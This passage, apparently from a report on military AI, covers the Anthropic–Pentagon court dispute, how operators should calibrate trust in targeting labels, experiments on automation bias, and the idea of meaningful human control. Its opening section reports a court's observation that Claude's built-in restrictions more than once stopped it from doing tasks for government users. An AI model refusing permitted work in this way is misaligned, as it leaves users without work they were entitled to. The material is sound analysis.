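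Bot Mutiny reports that the wording of the two laws explains much of the difference, and that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagree about the government's motive and give different weight to the same technical facts. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The California judge had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

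Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. If she is right about that effect, companies may become less willing to tell the military what their models cannot safely do. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, also criticised the uncertainty for contractors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

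The appeals ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force, even though the California court struck down the other designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case.

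Changing suppliers doesn't remove the risk, since the next company will also train each new version of its model. Michael has said that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model, and CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. A second supplier protects against a refusal or a sudden withdrawal. But the headquarters assistant would have to pass its tests again with the new model, because models can differ in how carefully they answer the same question. The army could keep the last approved version running in the meantime, but it would then be using an older model while the enemy adapts to it.

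## What determines the right level of trust?

When an army replaces the model in its headquarters assistant, officers have to decide how far to rely on software whose mistakes they have not yet seen. The drone's operator faces much the same decision with every label on the screen. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help even though it might not. Reliance is an act, such as approving a strike because the model labelled a vehicle as a tank. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually does its job.

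*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research builds on, explains why people's reliance on automation can differ from their trust in it. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. An operator may distrust the drone but follow its labels anyway because they have five other camera feeds to watch.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

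An operator's trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be wrong in every setting. Suppose the drone's labels are right 99% of the time over open fields but 60% of the time in villages, and four fifths of them come from open fields. The average is about 91%. An operator who trusts every label at that level trusts the drone too little over the fields and far too much in the villages. Lee and See therefore also want trust to be specific, meaning that it should change with the system's capability across functions, places and times.

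Knowing how accurate a model is doesn't tell an operator how to act on its output. Suppose a model labels vehicles correctly 90% of the time, and an operator who knows this accepts nine labels in ten but can't tell which ones are wrong. The operator's decisions will match the truth only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), whereas accepting every label would give 90%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A better view of the vehicles would help this operator more than training on how far to trust the model.

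Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reports that the university and the Pentagon launched a centre in 2023 to measure trust in AI, and that the field had no established standards for measuring calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes the centre's work with more than 80 soldiers, which included a survey about trust in AI weapons. However, a survey records attitudes, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from a review of 22 studies that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI when they should. Testers also need to record which labels the soldiers accepted and which of those were right.

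### What should change an operator's reliance

Operators should rely on a model more when it is more reliable in the current conditions, and less when its errors would do more harm. An operator can safely use a doubtful label to point a camera at a vehicle, but not to strike the vehicle. Operators can also rely on the model more if they can check its labels, for instance by asking another aircraft for a view from the side, because they will then probably catch a mistake before anyone fires.

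A short deadline makes people rely more on the machine without making it more accurate. If nobody can check a label in the 20 seconds available, the operator should let the vehicle go unless the label alone is reliable enough to justify the strike. The right level of trust also depends on how accurate the operator is without the machine. A model that is right 90% of the time deserves little weight in clear daylight, when the operator is right 97% of the time, but a good deal at dusk, when the same operator is right 70% of the time.

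People also mean more than accuracy when they call something trustworthy. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that separates capability and reliability from sincerity and ethics. A drone might hit enemy vehicles very reliably without accounting for the civilians beside them. A drone that holds fire more often could look worse on a test range but still be the better weapon.

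### When targets are rare

How much an operator should trust a label also depends on how common the target is. Suppose the drone's search area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are hostile, and the model flags 95% of hostile vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. On average it will flag 9.5 hostile vehicles and 49.5 civilian ones, so only about 16% of the flagged vehicles are hostile. An operator who hears that the detector is "95% accurate" and approves every flag would attack about five civilian vehicles for each hostile one.

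If half of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, as they might be close behind a front line, the same model would flag 475 hostile vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. Where the commander draws the search rectangle therefore strongly affects how much the operator should trust the labels.

Patriot crews faced this problem in Iraq in 2003. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, they deployed expecting heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Mistaking one sortie in about 4,600 for a missile would have produced as many false alarms as real attacks. This estimate is rough because not every aircraft flew near a battery, but the crews' trust in the system's missile identifications should have fallen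 sharply once friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

One remedy is to check each flag with a second detector. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 78% of the vehicles that both flag will be hostile. If it repeats the first detector's errors exactly, it will confirm every false alarm, and the share will stay at 16%.

Real pairs of detectors fall somewhere in between. If both have the same false-alarm rate *p*, the chance that both flag a given civilian vehicle is

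*p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general version of this formula and apply it to 15 language models judging whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Vehicle detectors may well differ from language models, but the borrowed figures show how much partial dependence could matter. The table assumes that the detectors' misses overlap to the same degree as their false alarms.

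| Checks that a vehicle must fail | Hostile vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Two, with identical errors | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Two, correlation 0.36 | 9.2 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Two, correlation 0.26 | 9.1 | 14.7 | 38% |
| Two, unrelated errors | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Three, unrelated errors | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |

Buying the second detector from another family would raise the share from 32% to 38%, still far below 78%. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Extra checks also let more hostile vehicles escape, because a vehicle escapes if any one check fails to flag it. Three unrelated checks miss 1.4 of the 10 hostile vehicles, compared with 0.5 for a single detector.

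The operator is also a check on the software, though not necessarily an independent one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that separate human teams make correlated mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy a reviewer's independence from the machine. To protect that independence, the drone's software could show the operator the picture without labels, record the operator's answer and only then reveal its own label. Both might still misidentify a harvester under a tarpaulin.

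### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose *p* is the probability that a vehicle is hostile, *B* is the benefit of a right strike and *C* is the cost of a wrong one. On average, a strike brings a benefit of *pB* and a cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is better than holding fire only if

*p > C ÷ (B + C)*

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, then *C* = 19*B* and the threshold is 95%. A single flag (16%) or two unrelated checks (78%) would not be enough, but three would. If *C* were three times *B*, the threshold would be 75% and two checks would be enough. Two officers who agree completely about the detector can therefore disagree about whether to strike, because they put different values on the lives at risk.

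The law of war includes some of this weighing. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), the legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that attackers may accept more uncertainty when a target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm to civilians. He rejects a single numerical threshold for every attack. How much uncertainty is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time available and the danger to the attacker's own forces.

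But the formula does not capture everything the law requires. If *B* were 100 times *C*, the threshold would fall to just under 1%. One vehicle in 100 in the search area is hostile, so the formula would allow the drone to attack any vehicle there without looking at it. The Pentagon's revised manual on the law of war forbids this. Commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, and a high value of *B* does not provide that information.

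The formula also leaves out the option of looking again. Commanders have to take feasible precautions to verify a target, so if the drone can safely circle for another ten minutes, a probability above the threshold doesn't excuse them from using the time. An analysis in Just Security criticises a coalition strike against ISIL, the Islamic State group, on this ground. The analysis found no suggestion that coalition forces were in danger or that fighters were about to escape. The coalition conceded in its report that its forces had seen no "overtly nefarious activity", only activity that fitted their picture of the target. Strikes must also be proportionate, so an operator who is certain that a vehicle is a tank may still have to hold fire because of civilians next to it.

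### Explanations, confidence scores and practice

Some have proposed improving the operator's judgement by having the software explain each label, perhaps by highlighting the part of the image that most affected it, but the experimental results are disappointing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, they were more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%.

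*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations slightly increased appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice), by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But they did not help people catch errors, since people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When advice is usually right, people can score higher on this measure just by accepting more of it.

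An explanation would be more useful if it pointed to something the operator could check. If the software highlights a long tube as a gun barrel, an operator who knows farm machinery may recognise it as the pipe through which a harvester unloads grain. In a blurred picture, the same highlight might only make the wrong label more convincing. Wood warns that explanations can create a false sense of security.

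Confidence scores look more promising, at least when people can learn what the scores mean. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right over 50 rounds. The scores were the only useful clue, and people were told after each round whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of people failed to adapt.

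Operators in combat rarely get such prompt and reliable feedback. An enemy may also make the confidence scores misleading for certain objects, since a good decoy is one that the model labels as a tank with high confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve the joint decisions of people and AI.

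Scores can also overstate accuracy when targets are rarer than they were in testing. Suppose that half of the engineers' test images show hostile vehicles, and that "hostile" labels with a score of 95% are right 95% of the time in those tests. In the area with one hostile vehicle in 100, a "hostile" label with the same score would be right only about 16% of the time, even if the vehicles looked just like those in the tests. The software could correct for this if someone entered the expected share of hostile vehicles, but the commander sent the drone partly to find out how many there are.

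Wood puts more faith in long practice with one system. His model is the handler of a military dog, who cannot see into the animal's mind but learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Handlers of an AI system would join it during training, try to trick or break it, work with it in the field and help technicians investigate its failures. They would also be responsible for what it did and for halting any strike they thought too dangerous.

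An operator who has spent a month fooling the drone with tarpaulins and drainpipes should know its weaknesses better than one who has only read the manual, but could still miss rare faults. If the drone attacks a civilian vehicle on one flight in 500, an operator who watches 300 flights has about a 55% chance of never seeing it happen.

Wood concedes that the analogy has limits. AI systems fail because of problems like poisoned data and electronic warfare rather than fear or frenzy, so a handler has to watch for different signs. Attachment can also be dangerous. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood argues for the method but does not test it, and it seems best suited to a system whose model stays the same long enough to become familiar.

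### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply the idea of calibrated trust too widely. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches and consults an AI tool, which correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about which path was shorter, but length was a poor basis for the decision.

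They argue that calibration presupposes that someone can establish the right answer, that the standard for judging it stays the same while people use the tool, and that the goals and options are already settled. These assumptions hold for "small-world" problems but not for "large-world" ones, where people may not know all their options and the software's advice can change what they want.

The drone's operator faces a fairly small-world question, because a vehicle either is or isn't armoured. Even so, an operator who trusts the label "tank" exactly as much as its accuracy justifies could approve a terrible strike if the crew has abandoned the tank and children are playing on it. Whether to attack the column at all is a larger question, which depends on what the enemy will do next and what the commander is trying to achieve.

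Defenders of calibrated trust can fairly reply that Benk and Sokol accept it for well-defined problems and object only to using it as a general-purpose goal. Recognising vehicles is a well-defined problem, and misplaced trust in a system that does it can kill people. Defenders can also point to the framework from Guo and colleagues, which compares people's decisions with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only after someone has decided what each outcome is worth.

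The action threshold has the same limitation, because a commander cannot look up the value of destroying one tank. The defenders' reply therefore works better for the drone's labels, a sample of which testers can check against known vehicles, than for the headquarters assistant. If an officer asks the assistant to rank ten possible targets by their importance to the campaign, nobody has a correct ranking to compare with its answer.

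## How do soldiers and officers rely on AI advice in experiments?

To tell whether people trust a machine too much or too little, researchers need to know when the machine is right. Most experiments on military advice therefore use tasks with a correct answer, such as deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or whether a man is holding a rifle or a camera. The researchers then look for automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the advice more than its accuracy warrants.

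Three recent experiments with military participants found less automation bias than legal and ethical writing about targeting software would suggest. That writing often assumes the bias will lead people to approve the software's recommendations without scrutiny, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). An earlier experiment with civilians found a great deal of automation bias.

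### Following wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds, each with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

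People changed their answer in about 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who had failed every practice round switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those with a perfect practice score.

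A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so switching does not by itself show automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by looking carefully at the aircraft.

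The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI attitudes and AI background. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

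The reason for the difference between the cadets and the public is less clear. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and far more people had used AI tools by 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, which helps, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The two groups also differed in nationality and sex, and only 45% of the cadets invited to take part completed the survey.

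Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because a participant's background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Perhaps the cadets instead learned to recognise the aircraft and needed less help.

Civilians deferred to a machine far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a second opinion, which agreed or disagreed with theirs at random. They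 then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory changed their identification in 58% of cases, and the 423 online did so in 67%. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 68% of their identifications when a humanlike robot that talked to them disagreed, and 65% when a plain machine displayed its disagreement in a text box.

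These results do not show how a trained drone crew would behave, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not imitate real military procedures. The robot had introduced itself as fallible but gave no error rate, and participants never learned whether an answer had been right. They did not know that the robot's advice was random, and they assumed throughout, without any evidence, that it was competent.

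The difference between these civilians and those in the aircraft survey is smaller than it looks. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed, whereas the aircraft survey's 23% rate also includes cases where the advice agreed with the participant and gave no reason to switch. Because the advice was random, it agreed about half the time. If nearly all the switches came from the other half, people changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

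### Rejecting or ignoring right advice

The West Point study also reported algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but the figures don't support this well. The AI's advice should have been correct in about half of the cadets' 516 easy rounds, or roughly 258, and the researchers counted 229 rejections of correct advice. Taken literally, this means the cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in a first answer.

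Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the system or human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias.

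The choice of participants is a major strength, because Israel's armed forces already use such systems. But the participants' preference for human sources does not show which source they judged correctly. If the officers' information was no better than the software's, participants may have trusted the software too little or the officers too much. Reluctance to approve strikes that would harm many civilians could also be good judgement, whatever its cause. Shereshevsky himself says readers should treat the results of a single study with caution.

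People may be especially wary of moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. These are participants' own explanations of their decisions, which may differ from what influenced them.

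*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment that measured choices as well as opinions. Each of 81 trainee officers watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot or hold fire, playing a gunner who was protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. A person appeared with either a weapon or a harmless camera or phone. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels like those that recognition software produces, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

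The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no detectable effect on them. The researchers therefore blurred the footage for another 27, expecting people to rely more on the software when they could see less. The labels again had no significant effect.

| Label on the clip | Right decisions, clear footage | Right decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
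| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

With blurred footage, the trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, almost certainly by chance. The blurred round produced only about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. It is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one.

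In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest two explanations. They had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust what they see for themselves. Many trainees also reported that after noticing one wrong label, they distrusted all the later ones, including the correct ones.

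Yet the trainees did need help with some clips. One harmless object was an unusually shaped camera. When clear footage showed a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers' model gave a 94% chance of a right decision if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held the camera. So the trainees usually shot the person with the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

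A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes. But in this set of clips, the model showed no difference between correct and incorrect labels in clear footage, though it did not include a separate test of the camera clips. By ignoring the software, the trainees avoided its mistakes but still made their own, and they remained highly confident when they were wrong.

The trainees' opinions did not match their choices very well. In the blurred round, they said a correct label had helped them in 38% of cases and an incorrect one had hurt them in 45%, but neither effect appeared in their decisions. An army that asks operators whether its software influences them could be similarly misled.

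### Test records and explanations

The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser with a good test record, as sensible users should. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested and trained. The cadets switched about as often for an algorithm (6.5%) as for a human (6.1%). The comparable members of the public switched about equally often for well-tested advisers (11.7%) and less-tested ones (11.4%).

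The ratio between the cadets' two switching rates is more informative than the rates themselves, because Kahn and colleagues report an overall rate of 14% elsewhere in the paper. That is higher than either rate, so they presumably calculated the two rates on a different basis. The description of one adviser as well tested was also misleading, because that adviser was wrong as often as the other. The cadets could not have known this, and in real life their response would usually be right, provided the tests covered the conditions of use.

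In the nine-country survey, people with above-average trust in AI were considerably more likely to switch their answers when the algorithm was described as having completed its testing. The description had little effect on people with less trust. An army that publishes better test results might therefore persuade mainly the officers who already trust AI.

Explanations had a clearer effect in the Israeli study, where they reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract. Shereshevsky's own summary makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two sources. These results seem to conflict with the civilian experiments described in the previous section, in which explanations did little to help people catch errors.

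The two sets of results can both be true, because officers can approve more recommendations without choosing better among them. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are justified, and officers approve 60. With explanations, they approve 75. The explanations have helped if all 15 extra strikes are justified, but have made a bad outcome more likely if 10 of them are unjustified. The officers' "aversion" falls by the same amount in both cases, so researchers would need to report approvals of justified and unjustified recommendations separately to tell the difference.

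### Why the results differ

The experiments gave participants very different opportunities to check the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | In the easier rounds | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | In the easier rounds | Followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% and 18.2% of cases |
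| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | No | Reversed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More easily with explanations | Preferred information from people |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes, by watching the clip | Labels had no detectable effect |

The ability to check matters because it changes how likely people are to be right without help. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, on a question with two possible answers. If their errors are unrelated and they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

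*b(1 − a) ÷ [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]*

Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time. Someone who is right 52% of the time, like the public in the practice rounds, should usually switch to the adviser's answer when they disagree, because the adviser will be right in 79% of those cases. For someone with the cadets' 77%, the figure is 54%, so switching would help only slightly. For someone who can see the object plainly and is right 95% of the time, it is only 17%. People with the same opinion of a machine could therefore sensibly rely on it to very different degrees.

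People can act only on what they believe about their own accuracy and the machine's. In Holbrook's online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Those who reversed an answer had been about 50% confident in it, compared with 67% for those who kept theirs. Their choices fit their beliefs, but they were wrong about the robot. The Australian trainees had the opposite problem with the camera. They were sure of themselves when they should have looked at the label.

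Feedback can correct such beliefs, but it may correct them too much or too little. Holbrook's participants never learned that the robot was guessing. The Australian trainees could sometimes see that a label was wrong, and many then dismissed the rest. Neither group had a chance to learn which labels to trust, for example if the software was good with rifles and poor with cameras.

Time pressure probably matters too, but these experiments do not isolate it. Horowitz and Kahn shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft in the same rounds. People switched about three percentage points more often in those rounds, and either change could have caused it. The harder rounds also always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to answer, yet they deferred the most. The extra time helped them little because they could no longer see the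 marked images. Some Australian trainees felt no urgency during their 20-second clips and could spend the time watching the person on the screen.

The effect of high stakes is less clear. Israeli participants became warier of the software when a strike would cause more collateral damage. Holbrook and colleagues reminded their participants that errors could kill children, and most still deferred. But Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their minds if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies. Both groups may have been reluctant to kill on a machine's advice. If so, high stakes would make the drone's operator question the label "armoured vehicle" more than the message "no civilians detected", although a mistake in either could cause the same deaths.

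Expertise could explain some of the pattern, since the military participants generally deferred less than the civilians. However, no experiment compared soldiers and civilians who were equally good at the same task and did it at the same time, and the Israeli and Australian studies had no civilian group. Expertise also doesn't always improve reliance, because people who are confident in their own judgement can reject good advice as well as bad.

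In one safeguard from the previous section, the drone's software records the operator's answer before showing its own label. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all answered before they received advice, and many still changed their minds, so answering first does not stop people from deferring to the machine. The safeguard's main value may be the record it leaves, which lets a second officer see that the operator originally identified a harvester and ask what changed.

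### What a short simulation cannot show

In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was no better than chance. A fielded system might be right 99% of the time, and people may rely on it differently. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for targeting software, experiments in which the advice is often wrong will underestimate automation bias.

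A realistic error rate would be almost impossible to study in ten rounds. If the advice is wrong once in 100 times, about 90% of participants will never see a mistake. At that rate, an officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day for four weeks will see 1,400, of which about 14 will be wrong. The experiments cannot show whether that officer will still be checking carefully by the end of the month, because the median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes and the Australian session took about 20.

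Short simulations also leave out most of the conditions under which people make decisions in war. The cadets received very little course credit for taking part, no commander was waiting for their answers, and nobody died if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Officers who would have been sceptical in an experiment might then approve a bad strike because they were following orders.

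The West Point study also did not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software did not flag it. The cadets always had an aircraft in front of them and a question to answer. The drone's operator might watch an empty-looking field for an hour, and the experiment does not show whether they would notice a tank that the model had missed.

Other possible effects would take months to develop. Dobos and colleagues describe a concern about what philosophers call moral deskilling, in which officers who repeatedly leave ethical judgements to software lose the ability to make them. They also describe moral buffering, in which people feel less guilt because they can share the blame with a machine. Both are plausible, but a single experimental session can't confirm or rule out either.

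An experiment on individual decisions also provides little information about the total number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If officers approved 80% of the human recommendations and 60% of the AI's, they would show a clear aversion to the software but still approve 30 strikes a day with it, compared with 80 a year without it.

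A longer exercise could answer some of these questions. Crews could use a mostly accurate system for several weeks, at the pace and with the sleep they would have in combat, while testers planted a few known errors. If the crews caught eight of ten planted errors in the first week but only three of ten in the fourth, their commanders would have evidence that they were checking less carefully. The commanders could then shorten shifts or reduce the number of targets before this happened with live weapons.

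## What does it mean for a human to be in control of a weapon?

The debate has centred on the standard of "meaningful human control" since 2013, but diplomats, lawyers and philosophers disagree about who has it. One disputed case is an operator who approves thirty labels in a row without looking, and so is in the loop but decides almost nothing. Another is a commander who plans a mission carefully but then loses contact with the drone and can no longer change anything, despite having already decided a great deal.

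### Where the phrase came from

The phrase came from criticism of British policy. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly made the assessments that the law of war requires. Yet in March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control".

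Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, drew attention to the conflict between these statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed out that somebody sets the parameters of every autonomous weapon's mission, so a bare promise of human control might exclude no weapons.

The group wanted meaningful control over each attack. The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why a specific object has been suggested as a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. One attack could include several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to make further attacks that each needed fresh thought.

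The phrase "meaningful human control" spread without the words "over individual attacks". According to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people should keep meaningful control over weapons of war "in one way or another". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that readers could take the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. An army could control a drone as a system, by testing it and locking its settings, without anyone considering the particular vehicle it attacks.

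Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, feared that meaningful human control would become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" if it was left undefined. They found that some people saw it as a way to make sure weapons could comply with existing law, while others wanted a new legal requirement, under which a weapon that obeyed every existing rule could still be illegal. A new requirement would need to solve a problem that existing rules don't, and Horowitz and Scharre identified three candidates: nobody might be accountable after a malfunction, people might stop making moral judgements that only people can make, and armies might build weapons that do enormous damage when they fail.

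Their own definition requires a person to make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, knowing enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and its users' training, must also make effective control possible. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a bulb lights up does not meet this definition. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets it because the pilot makes a judgement, even though all the information behind that judgement comes from sensors and computers.

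Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, judged the standard of "meaningful human control" to be "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone spelled out what it means in practice. Richard Moyes, who coined the phrase at Article 36, has defended its openness. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) says the word "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to work out what kind of control they need. Roff and Moyes start from two widely shared beliefs: that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that pressing "fire" whenever a computer prompts it is not control. They then list what increases control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely action and a chance to intervene; and accountability. They describe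 the decision about how much of each is enough as largely political.

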